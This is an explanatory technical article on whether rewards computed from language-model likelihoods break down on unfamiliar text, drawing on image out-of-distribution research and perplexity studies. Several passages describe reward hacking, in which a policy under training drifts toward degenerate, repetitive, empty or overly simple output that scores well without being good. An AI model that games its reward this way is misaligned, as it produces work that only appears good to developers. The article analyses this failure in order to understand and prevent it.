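# Do rewards built from model likelihoods break down far from the training data?

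## What are likelihood-derived rewards, and how could they fail?

Likelihood-derived rewards are training signals that developers compute from a language model's own log-probabilities. To improve a model by trial and error, developers need a score for the quality of each answer. Human judges can provide one at some cost, and a program can provide one when it can check the answer, as in arithmetic. A language model already assigns a probability to any text, so developers can get some kind of score for every answer without judges or checkers. Several widely used training methods rely on such scores.

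The worry about these rewards comes from work on images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don’t Know?*, challenged the assumption that a generative model gives low likelihoods to unfamiliar inputs. For instance, an image model trained on animals and vehicles can give higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to pictures like those it was trained on. If a language model has the same defect and its probabilities serve as a reward, training will push towards text whose probability the model gets wrong.

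### Tokens, policies and two measures of distributions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prefix, meaning the prompt and the tokens generated so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To write a response, a program draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the prefix and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

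log π(y∣x) = log π(y₁∣h₁) + log π(y₂∣h₂) + … + log π(yₙ∣hₙ)

Here π is the model, x the prompt, y a response of n tokens, and hₜ the prefix before token t. The sum is the log-likelihood of the response. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.09 and log-likelihood −2.41, using natural logarithms. Each token's log-probability is at most zero, so adding a token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged, and the sum therefore tends to favour short responses. Many methods divide by n, which removes that tendency and favours text whose tokens are predictable on average.

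Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy, a rule for choosing the next token. The training program samples complete responses (rollouts) from the policy, computes a reward for each, and adjusts the parameters to make high-reward responses more probable. The reward is a proxy for quality, so it can rise without the improvement the developer wanted, which is called reward hacking. With likelihood-derived rewards, the particular concern is degenerate text, meaning output that is repetitive, malformed, empty or nearly without content.

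Two quantities recur in the mathematics. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution p departs from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)]

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is zero when the distributions p and q agree and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q can change its value, because it is an average over outcomes drawn from p. When p is the policy in training, the average is over the policy's own samples, and the divergence is usually called reverse KL. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), measures how spread out a single distribution is. It is zero for a model that is certain of one outcome and 0.69 for a fair coin.

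### The implicit reward of direct preference optimisation

The best-known likelihood-derived reward falls out of a short piece of algebra. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators look at two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit an explicit reward model to those choices: a language model with an additional output layer that returns a single score, r(x,y). They then train the policy π to maximise

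E_π[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where E_π is the average over the policy's rollouts, π_ref is the reference model (usually the policy's own starting point), and β sets the price of moving away from it.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring sequence, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the optimal policy spreads probability over many sequences. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate.

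To find that optimum, write the KL divergence out as an average, so that the objective becomes

E_π[r(x,y) − β log(π(y∣x)/π_ref(y∣x))]

Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising

E_π[log( π(y∣x) / (π_ref(y∣x) exp(r(x,y)/β)) )]

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one over all responses. Let Z(x) be whatever it does sum to, and define

π_opt(y∣x) = π_ref(y∣x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

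The quantity to minimise is now KL(π‖π_opt) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence has its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π_opt. Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π_opt as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar short proof.

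Rafailov and colleagues took the logarithm of the formula and solved it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log[π_opt(y∣x)/π_ref(y∣x)] + β log Z(x)

Any policy can replace π_opt, and the scaled log-ratio is then that policy's implicit reward. With β = 0.1, the default in their experiments, a response with log-likelihood −40 under the trained model and −50 under the reference model has a log-ratio of 10 and an implicit reward of 1.0. Training has made this response about 22,000 times more likely. A response with log-likelihoods of −140 and −150 has the same implicit reward, because the reward depends only on the difference.

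The remaining term, β log Z(x), requires a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's for the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual model of human choice, needs only this difference. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ as σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ is the logistic function. For example, a response with implicit reward 1.0 should beat one with implicit reward 0 about 73% of the time. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the annotators' choices by raising this predicted probability for each recorded pair, with no separate reward model and no rollouts during training. Because the prompt-dependent term is dropped, implicit rewards are comparable only between responses to the same prompt.

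The log-ratio form does not restrict which preferences a model can express. Rafailov and colleagues proved that if the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, every reward function equals exactly one reward of this form plus a term that depends only on the prompt. So if implicit rewards go wrong on unfamiliar text, the cause must be what a finite network learns from a finite set of comparisons.

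### Five families of reward

Other methods use log-probabilities more directly. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) considers the average log-likelihood of a response under a frozen copy of the starting policy. Each prompt combines a request with checkable constraints, such as a required count of numbers, but the frozen model scores the response given only the request. This score is meant to measure whether the response still answers the request after the policy has learned to satisfy the constraints. One version exponentiates the average and adds it, times a small coefficient, to the reward for satisfying the constraints.

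On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own rollouts, using a teacher model's log-probabilities as feedback on each token. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have adopted the method in large training pipelines, and also documents runs that collapse into overlong and repetitive text.

A policy can also supply its own reward. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang et al., 2025) rewards a policy for self-certainty, the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary to the policy's next-token distribution. Like the log-likelihood, self-certainty is computed from log-probabilities, but it averages them over the whole vocabulary at each position, whichever token the policy chose. It therefore rises when the policy gives very small probabilities to the tokens it doesn't choose.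 Related methods reward low entropy instead.

When a dataset contains a reference answer, the policy can write out its reasoning and then be rewarded with the log-probability it assigns to that answer. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions of this reward. Without the logarithm, the reward is the probability that the policy would produce the reference answer exactly. For a long answer, that probability is close to zero whatever the reasoning, so the policy has almost nothing to learn from. With the logarithm, the reward still distinguishes very small probabilities from even smaller ones.

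| Family | Reward | Text scored | Scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio to a reference model | β[log π(y∣x) − log π_ref(y∣x)] | A whole response; in DPO training, one from a recorded pair | The trained model and the reference model |
| A fixed model's likelihood of the output | (1/n) log q(y∣x) | The policy's rollout | A frozen model q, often the starting policy |
| A teacher's token log-probabilities | log q(yₜ∣hₜ) at each token | Each token of the student's rollout | A frozen teacher q |
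| The policy's own confidence | (1/n) Σₜ KL(U‖π(·∣hₜ)), with U uniform | The next-token distributions along the policy's rollout | The policy itself |
| Likelihood of a known answer | log π(a∣x,z) | A reference answer a, placed after the policy's reasoning z | The policy itself |

The last two columns matter most for what follows. A frozen model that scores rollouts has to score whatever the policy writes, including text that no one anticipated. If the reward is the policy's own confidence, the policy controls both the text and the scorer. If the reward is the likelihood of a known answer, the scored text is fixed, and the policy can change only the reasoning before the answer and the probabilities it assigns.

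### Why entropy matters

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and a fixed model q gives them probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Their log-probabilities are −0.357 and −1.204. Let the policy choose A with probability p. If the reward is log q and nothing else, the expected reward is

−0.357p − 1.204(1 − p)

The expected reward rises linearly with p, so the best policy always answers A, even though the model q used for the reward gives B a 30% chance. This policy's average reward is −0.357, compared with −0.611 for a policy that copies q exactly.

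Now add the policy's entropy to the objective. The policy that always answers A has zero entropy and stays at −0.357. An even split scores −0.780 + 0.693 = −0.087. The policy that copies q has an entropy of 0.611, which cancels its expected reward of −0.611 and brings the total to zero. No policy does better, because for any π and q

E_π[log q(y)] + H(π) = −KL(π‖q)

and a KL divergence cannot be negative. Maximising a log-likelihood reward plus entropy is the same thing as minimising the reverse KL to q, and its optimum is q itself.

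Cui and colleagues use this identity to interpret on-policy distillation as reinforcement learning. They apply it token by token, at prefixes that the student has written and that stay fixed during each update. The weight on a sampled token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. Once the student matches the teacher at some prefix, the weight is zero for every token there, so that prefix contributes nothing to the update. A bare log-likelihood reward has no such stopping point, because A still scores better than B however often the policy already chooses A.

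Between the two extremes, the outcome depends on the entropy term's weight α, with the optimum proportional to q raised to the power 1/α. In the example, a weight of 0.5 gives A a probability of 0.84, and a weight of 0.1 gives it 0.9998. The KL penalty in the preference objective contains an entropy term of this kind with weight β, so a small β allows a very sharp policy. Sharpness also determines which flaws in q matter. A policy that copies q reproduces each flaw as often as q would generate it, whereas a fully sharpened policy depends only on what q ranks highest.

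For long outputs, the sequence ranked highest by likelihood can look very different from a typical sample. If we draw 100 tokens independently from the same q, the most probable sequence is A repeated 100 times, but its probability is about 3 in 10¹⁶, and nearly every real sample contains around 70 As. The sequences that together hold almost all the probability form the typical set. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) uses the formal definition from information theory, in which the typical set contains the sequences whose average negative log-probability per draw is close to the entropy of the distribution. Here the entropy is 0.611 and the all-A sequence averages 0.357, which puts it well outside the typical set.

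### Three causes of failure

Zhang and colleagues give two possible explanations for the image results. Pictures of house numbers may really be probable under the distribution that produced the animal photographs, or they may be probable only under the model's imperfect estimate of it. They argue for the second. Both are also possible for text, where each leads to a different failure, and learning from preferences adds a third.

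Estimation error is the gap between the probability a model gives an unfamiliar input and the true probability. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) defines it as log p_model − log p_true, so a positive value means overestimation. One example in the paper is "Certain nak indicate liberationing among theorter codity voters vandalized", a string that no corpus is likely to contain. Suppose its true log-probability is −90 and a model gives it −70. A reward equal to the model's log-likelihood is then 20 units too high. Because nobody knows the true probabilities of English sentences, LeBrun and colleagues trained one model on web text, treated its output as the language to learn, and trained other models on samples from it. Those models gave too little probability to sentences of the language and too much to corrupted ones. This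 pattern would be the most damaging for a likelihood-derived reward, but the evidence comes from models of GPT-2's generation learning an artificial language.

Target mismatch occurs when a model's probabilities are accurate but high probability does not mean high quality. Rafailov and colleagues mention a misconception that half of all people believe. A perfect model of what people write would give it a probability of 0.5, or a log-probability of −0.69. If one person in ten writes the correct answer, that answer has a log-probability of −2.30, so a log-likelihood reward is higher for the misconception. A more accurate language model would not help, because the probabilities were already right.

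Missing coverage means that the training data do not determine the reward of responses unlike those they contain. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, each with probability 1/3 under the reference model, and the only recorded judgement is that A is better than B. The DPO loss then depends only on how probable A is relative to B. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.06, 0.02 and 0.92, because A is three times as probable as B in both. With β = 0.1, C's implicit reward is −0.05 under the first policy, below A's 0.06, but 0.10 under the second, above A's −0.17.

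An explicit reward model trained on the same judgement could also give C any reward, since its loss depends only on the difference between its rewards for A and B. Missing coverage is therefore not specific to likelihoods, and evidence of it does not show that implicit rewards inherit the image models' defect. With DPO, however, the undetermined reward also defines a policy, so the model that rates C highest already answers C 92% of the time.

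Finding that bad text receives a high reward is not enough to tell these causes apart. For example, after a response has repeated one phrase twenty times, another repetition really is probable, so a model that gives it a high probability may be making no error. If the model is making an error, it is more likely to be in the first few repetitions, where ordinary writers would have stopped repeating the phrase. Attributing the problem to estimation error requires some information about the true probabilities, while attributing it to missing coverage requires showing that comparisons involving the neglected responses would change the result.

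### Far from which training data?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) means unlike the data a particular model trained on. A method with a likelihood-derived reward can involve several models and datasets. The scoring model learned its probabilities from one body of text, the preference comparisons may cover a much narrower range of text, and the starting policy tends to produce certain kinds of responses. A response can be far from one of these and close to the others.

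For example, in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) train implicit and explicit reward models on a set of preference comparisons and test them on paraphrased and translated responses, and on mathematics and code. These all differ from the preference data, but a paraphrase of an English answer is still familiar to the underlying language model, which was trained on a vast amount of English. By contrast, on-policy distillation can require a teacher model to score the next token of a clumsy, half-finished solution that is ordinary output for a weak student but that the teacher may almost never write.

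Rafailov and colleagues did not have the language model that produced the responses in their dialogue data, so they first trained their own starting model on the preferred responses to bring the reference model closer to the data it would have to score. A KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not how close the reference model is to that data. A policy that has hardly moved can therefore still produce responses that no annotator compared.

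## How do likelihoods behave on unfamiliar inputs?

Nalisnick and colleagues trained an image model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of subjects such as dogs, ships and trucks. On average, the model gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers from Google Street View (the SVHN dataset) than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. They reported the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in a picture, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The average was 3.46 for the new photographs and 2.39 for the house numbers. Each picture has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so the average log-likelihood was about 3,300 bits higher for the house numbers.

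Glow is a normalising flow, which turns an image into random noise through a series of reversible steps and computes an exact likelihood. The anomaly also appeared in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones much as a language model predicts tokens, and in a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits higher likelihoods than new pictures of clothing, by a similar margin. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have removed it. The anomaly did not occur in reverse, since a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods than house numbers.

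Even so, samples from the CIFAR-10 model never look like house numbers, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. That is reassuring if the only goal is to generate pictures, but a search procedure or a policy in training can reach inputs that sampling never would.

### Simple images score highest

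In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) compared likelihoods across twelve image datasets with the size of each image after compression by PNG and similar programs. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9 with every compressor they tried. For models trained on clothing, it was below −0.75. In a controlled test, they started with images of random noise and averaged the pixels in larger and larger blocks until only one flat colour remained. The log-likelihood rose as the blocks grew, although blocky noise is no more like a photograph of, say, a truck than fine-grained noise is.

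The table gives some of their results for models trained on CIFAR-10. Each figure is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar picture gets a higher likelihood than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value near zero means the unfamiliar picture almost always gets the higher likelihood.

| Unfamiliar pictures | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.002 |
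| Flat colours | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.582 | 0.526 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.599 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Likelihood separates random noise from photographs perfectly, but it is too high for unfamiliar pictures that are simpler than the training data. A reward with this defect would consistently push a policy towards simplicity.

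Arithmetic partly explains why a model can give unfamiliar inputs high likelihoods. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) applies an identity to whole datasets: the average log-likelihood that a model p gives to data from a distribution q is −KL(q‖p) − H(q). The entropy term, H(q), doesn't depend on the model, and it lowers the score of any varied dataset. Suppose real data fall evenly on 1,000 outcomes, and a model gives them 99% of its probability but puts the other 1% on an outcome Z that never occurs. Each real outcome then has a probability of 0.00099, so real data have an average log-likelihood of −6.92, from a KL of 0.01 and an entropy of 6.91. A dataset containing only Z has a KL of 4.61 and no entropy, so its average log-likelihood is −4.61. This nearly perfect model generates Z in only 1% of samples, but Z is about ten times as likely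 as any real outcome, so a policy that maximised the model's log-likelihood would produce Z every time.

The fault in that example is a very small estimation error. If Z really did occur 1% of the time, every likelihood would be about the same and the model would be right, but the policy would still produce only Z. The cause would then be target mismatch.

### The typical set

Under the typical-set explanation, the image models may have made no mistake. The most probable sequence can lie well outside the typical set, as in the 100 draws of A and B, because typical sequences are individually less probable but far more numerous. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails has a probability of about 8 in 10¹⁵, which is 3.5 billion times smaller.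 But there are 17 trillion such sequences, and together they account for about 13% of the probability. Sequences with 85 to 95 heads account for about 94%.

The typicality paper by Nalisnick and colleagues applies this reasoning to images. In a normal distribution with d dimensions, the density is highest at the mean, yet nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about √d standard deviations away from it. If the mean is a uniformly grey image, no sample will look grey. Similarly, an all-black image had the highest density of any input they tested on their clothing model, but the model never generated one. House numbers could also have high density under a model trained on photographs and almost never be sampled from it, like a run of all heads from the coin.

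If this is right, it should work to flag inputs whose log-likelihood is far from the training data's average in either direction. The paper proposes this two-sided test, which detected house numbers and digits in several of the difficult cases. But for the same pair of datasets, its success varied drastically between types of model, which suggests that the anomaly doesn't depend only on the data.

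In the coin example, all heads really is the most probable sequence, but nobody has shown that house numbers have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs. Zhang and colleagues, who attribute the anomaly to estimation error, argue that they do not. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, trace that conclusion to an assumption that the two image distributions never overlap. Adding even the slightest random noise to either would make them overlap everywhere. This is a fair objection to treating the true density of house numbers as exactly zero, but overlap alone would not make them more probable than photographs.

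*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that certain energy-based models, which learn an unnormalised score for each image, do give these outliers lower likelihoods. The higher likelihoods that other models give them may therefore come from the models more than from the data. But the same paper found that the energy-based models' densities can also be inaccurate away from the training data, so their agreement with intuition is weak evidence.

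### High density with little probability

The models above treat pixel values as continuous, so their likelihoods are densities, meaning probability per unit of volume. A region can have very high density but almost no probability if its volume is small enough. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) base their explanation on this fact in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. Simple images vary in fewer independent ways than complex ones; that is, they have a lower intrinsic dimension. In the space of all possible images, simple images lie on something like a thread, and photographs on something more like a sheet.

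Their worked example is a three-dimensional model made of two distant normal clusters. The familiar cluster holds nearly all the probability and has standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The unfamiliar cluster holds a tiny share δ of the probability and has standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The density at the centre of a normal cluster is proportional to its probability divided by the product of its standard deviations, which is about 1/(σ²ε) for the familiar cluster and δ/(σε²) for the unfamiliar one. The ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar density is therefore about δσ/ε. With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, the unfamiliar centre is ten times as dense, even though only one sample in a thousand comes from that cluster.

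This account explains why the anomaly occurs in only one direction. If the unfamiliar data were more complex than the training data, they would fill a larger volume, and a high density over that volume would give them a lot of probability. The model would then generate such images, which it does not. The account also explains how a model can do very well on every ordinary measure despite the anomaly, because an error within a very small volume hardly affects its samples or its fit to the training data. Kamkari and colleagues still treat it as an error, so their evidence belongs under estimation error.

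An experiment in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) is consistent with this account. Adding a very small amount of random noise to the house numbers lowered their likelihoods under a CIFAR-10 Glow model below those of the photographs. A steep fall is to be expected, because noise pushes an image off its thread in every direction at once. The experiment also undermines Nalisnick and colleagues' first explanation, that house numbers score well because their pixel values vary less. The noise raised the variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still far below the 0.06262 of CIFAR-10, yet the ranking reversed.

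Le Lan and Dinh argue that density is the wrong quantity even in a perfect model. If squares have sides evenly distributed between 0 and 1 metre, every square has the same density when measured by side. When the same squares are measured by area, one with a side of 0.1 metres has nine times the density of one with a side of 0.9, because squaring crowds the small values together. In general, a change of coordinates divides the density at each point by the factor by which it stretches space there. Le Lan and Dinh prove that for any continuous score of the inputs that stays above some positive minimum, there is a reversible change of coordinates that makes the density equal to that score. An image has no natural coordinates, so a ranking by pixel density depends partly on how cameras and file formats store colours.

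Much of this does not apply to text. A language model gives each string a probability, and renumbering the vocabulary does not change it, so Le Lan and Dinh say that their construction does not apply directly to discrete data. A string's likelihood is also its chance of appearing, so a string with a high likelihood cannot have a negligible chance of appearing. For example, a model will write a response with a probability of 0.2 in about one sample out of five.

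The remaining problem is how to group inputs. Le Lan and Dinh observe that the choice of tokens, or even of language, determines which inputs count as the same, and so changes their probabilities. Suppose a model agrees to a request 60% of the time, with that probability spread evenly over 100 wordings, and refuses the other 40% of the time with the single string "No." Each wording of the agreement has a probability of 0.6%, so the refusal is the most likely string. Although every probability in this example is correct, a reward equal to log-likelihood would favour the refusal because its probability isn't split among many wordings.

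### What the networks learn

The geometry shows that a model can put high density on house numbers without generating them, but it does not explain why a model trained on dogs and trucks would put high density there. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the reason in the architecture. They first point out that the training objective does not determine which unfamiliar pictures receive high likelihood. Any model that generalises must give some probability to pictures outside its training set, and that probability could be moved to other unfamiliar pictures without changing the likelihood of any training picture. The network's design and the training procedure determine where it goes.

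In the flows studied, each layer splits the pixels into two groups. A small network takes the first group and outputs a shift t and a scale s for each pixel x in the second, and the layer replaces x with (x + t)·exp(s). The log-likelihood includes the sum of the scales, so training increases them. But a large scale moves the result far from zero, where the noise distribution has low density, unless the shift has already cancelled most of x. An image therefore gets a high likelihood when the network can predict the second group of pixels from the first. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so this is possible for almost any picture with some structure, and especially easy in large patches of one colour. A flow trained only on clothing could predict the second group of pixels in images of handwritten digits.

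Kirichenko and colleagues then changed the flow's design. Reducing the capacity of the small networks improved the detection of unfamiliar images, and so did training the flow on high-level image features instead of raw pixels. Flows could also separate two datasets when explicitly trained to do so, so a lack of capacity does not explain the usual failure. These results are good evidence that the failure is an estimation error with a specific source. The model learns regularities that are true of nearly all images and assigns higher likelihood to any image that has them.

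The particular layers cannot be the whole cause, because PixelCNN has none of them. Lu and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern across architectures. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test photographs by the density each network assigned them, then compared that ranking with a ranking by simplicity, measured by JPEG file size. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the orderings were identical, was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model, and 0.73 for iGPT, a transformer that predicts pixels in sequence and so is the closest of these to a language model. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (Rao and Moyer, 2026) reports the same bias in rectified flow, the method used by recent image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.

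These correlations do not by themselves show an error, because a plain photograph of an aeroplane against the sky may really have a higher density than a particular cluttered street. In a more telling experiment, *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* removes simple photographs from training and trains new models on a single highly complex picture, the one with the lowest density in CIFAR-10. At two points in training, iGPT's ranking of the test photographs correlated 0.96 and 0.94 with its ranking after training on the full dataset. For Glow, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.84. An untrained iGPT showed almost no correlation (0.03), so its ordering emerges in training, whereas an untrained Glow already had a correlation of 0.48.

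One cluttered photograph contains no information about how common plain ones are, so the ranking in these models does not come from an accurate estimate of the data. The result is less general than the paper's title suggests, since PixelCNN++ lost the ordering when trained on one image (0.13) and ranked the photographs more by their resemblance to that image. The result also doesn't show how much of the bias remains in a model trained on plentiful data, where the data may favour simple images too.

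Lu and colleagues report another exception in DINOv2, a network trained to extract useful features from images, not to generate them. They computed a density for it from how strongly its features respond to small changes in the input. On CIFAR-10, its ranking was unrelated to those of the diffusion model and iGPT. On larger photographs from ImageNet, its ranking correlated with those of the diffusion model and a third network at between 0.54 and 0.57, and it also agreed with JPEG simplicity. The researchers think that enlarging the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures to fit DINOv2's input disturbed the ranking.

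The pattern extends beyond pictures. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, trained a flow model on two-second recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The real test segments with the highest likelihoods were completely flat. When they filtered out the fast activity from ordinary recordings, the smoothed versions got higher likelihoods than unfiltered recordings in about 98% of pairs. Distortions that did not simplify the signal lowered the likelihood. Likelihood worked well for detecting one of these, a change in the electrode against which the voltages are measured, with an AUROC above 0.92.

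In this study, recordings resampled at a higher rate, which are smoother as inputs to the model, became harder to detect by likelihood as the amount of training data grew, so a shortage of data is not the cause. The model also contained the information needed to tell the recordings apart. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, map an input back through the flow and test whether the resulting noise looks like independent draws from a normal distribution. On the heavily smoothed recordings, this test reached an AUROC of 0.990, while the likelihood from the same model scored 0.016. Much of the failure therefore comes from reducing everything the model computes to a single likelihood, which is the number a likelihood-derived reward uses.

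### Where likelihood works

The anomaly is far from universal. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) tested a normalising flow on 47 spreadsheet-style datasets. Ranking by likelihood alone gave an average AUROC of 0.858, higher than any of the 13 other detectors. The paper's explanation is that most of these datasets have fewer than 100 columns, compared with 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and that the columns predict one another much less well than neighbouring pixels do.

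The claim that the anomaly is rare depends partly on the paper's definition, which counts a dataset only if most of the other detectors beat the flow and the smallest of their margins is more than trivial. On a yeast dataset, the flow's AUROC was below 0.5 and 7 of the 13 other detectors beat it, but the dataset did not count because the smallest of those margins was only 0.0002. Most of the other detectors also scored below 0.5. It is sensible not to count a hard problem against the flow, but a reversed ranking (an AUROC below 0.5) is harmful to someone who plans to maximise the likelihood, whether or not other detectors also fail.

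Text has the features that this paper associates with trouble. A response can run to thousands of tokens, and nearby tokens strongly predict each other. This is a reason to expect the image results to be the better guide, though the argument is by analogy.

*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) reports a different exception. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still gave house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. The researchers then used a pretrained encoder to turn each image into a list of features, and likelihood separated the two sets when they trained a diffusion model on those features. In a larger test, with ImageNet as the familiar data and four other collections as the unfamiliar data, features from DINOv2 gave an average AUROC of 0.932. Features from MAE, an encoder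 that learns by filling in hidden patches of an image, gave only 0.638. Two detectors that do not use likelihood did little better on the MAE features, so the weakness there lies in the features.

We would expect this from Le Lan and Dinh's argument that the usefulness of a likelihood depends on the coordinates used to compute it. It offers only limited reassurance about rewards, because the methods in the previous section compute likelihoods over tokens, not over features that represent meaning. Even using features does not guarantee success with text. When Kim and colleagues tried their flow on numerical representations of text, the AUROC was 0.759 on a collection of news stories, 0.619 on Amazon reviews, and 0.501 on film reviews, which is no better than chance.

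### What perplexity detects in text

Lu and colleagues assert that language models also assign high likelihoods to simple text, such as repetitive or nearly meaningless strings. But all of their experiments use images, so evidence for this claim has to come from other work.

The usual likelihood score for text is perplexity, the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared two ways of detecting out-of-distribution text, perplexity-style scores and a classifier's confidence in its predictions, on 14 pairs of English datasets. The paper distinguishes background shifts, which change features such as genre or style that do not affect the label, from semantic shifts, such as a new topic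 or category. Language-model likelihood was consistently better than classifier confidence at detecting background shifts and worse at detecting semantic shifts. Both methods generally failed on challenge data, which researchers design to expose models' weaknesses.

Token likelihoods depend more on style than on what a text is about, much as pixel likelihoods depend more on texture and colour than on what a picture shows. This suggests that a likelihood-based reward may fail to penalize a fluent response with the wrong content, and may penalize a correct response in an unusual style. But the study does not show a reversal like the one with house numbers. A detector can perform worse than one based on a classifier's confidence and still rank unfamiliar text below familiar text most of the time.

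A reward also has to judge the quality of text, which is a different task from detecting whether the text is unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) tests how well perplexity tracks quality in models that write an output in response to an input, such as a summary of an article. On summaries of news articles like those in the training data, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between perplexity and human ratings of quality was 0.256. On summaries of chat conversations, which were unfamiliar to the model, it fell to 0.068. Ignoring ties, this means perplexity put about 63% of pairs of outputs in the right order on familiar material and 53% on unfamiliar material, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation kept falling as the material became less familiar. Translation showed a milder version of the same trend, with quality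 measured automatically instead of by human ratings.

Perplexity was thus a weak guide to quality even on familiar inputs and close to useless on unfamiliar ones. The experiment doesn't show why. The model's probability estimates for unfamiliar summaries may have been wrong, or they may have been accurate while people rated the summaries by other criteria. The artificial-language study by LeBrun and colleagues is still the clearest evidence of estimation error in text.

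All three text studies date from 2021 and 2022, and models have become much better at predicting text since then. Better prediction should shrink estimation error on the kinds of text that people write. It would not remove the effects of typical sets or of meanings with few wordings, which would be present even in a perfect model. The studies also scored text that people had written or corrupted, or that a model had generated in ordinary use. Training pushes a policy toward whatever scores highest, and searching a language model for its single most probable output imitates that process more closely.

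## What do a model's most probable outputs look like?

A random sample is almost never a model's single most probable output (the mode). *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models (2026)* explains why with a biased coin similar to the one in the previous section. But a search for high likelihood moves directly toward the mode, so the most probable texts matter for a likelihood-derived reward even if ordinary users never see them.

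A search program can find a model's most probable output without scoring every possible text, even though the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Each extra token lowers a text's total log-likelihood, so the program can drop any partial text that already scores below the best complete one found so far. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) used this method to find a translation model's most probable German version of each of 2,169 English sentences. For 51.8% of the sentences, it was the empty string, a translation that ends before the first word. The same was true of almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens.

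Developers had not noticed because they used beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each step. When it kept ten, beam search never returned an empty translation. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, was 30.3, compared with 2.1 for exact search. Beam search produced usable translations because it often failed to find the model's most probable one, which it missed for 57.7% of the sentences.

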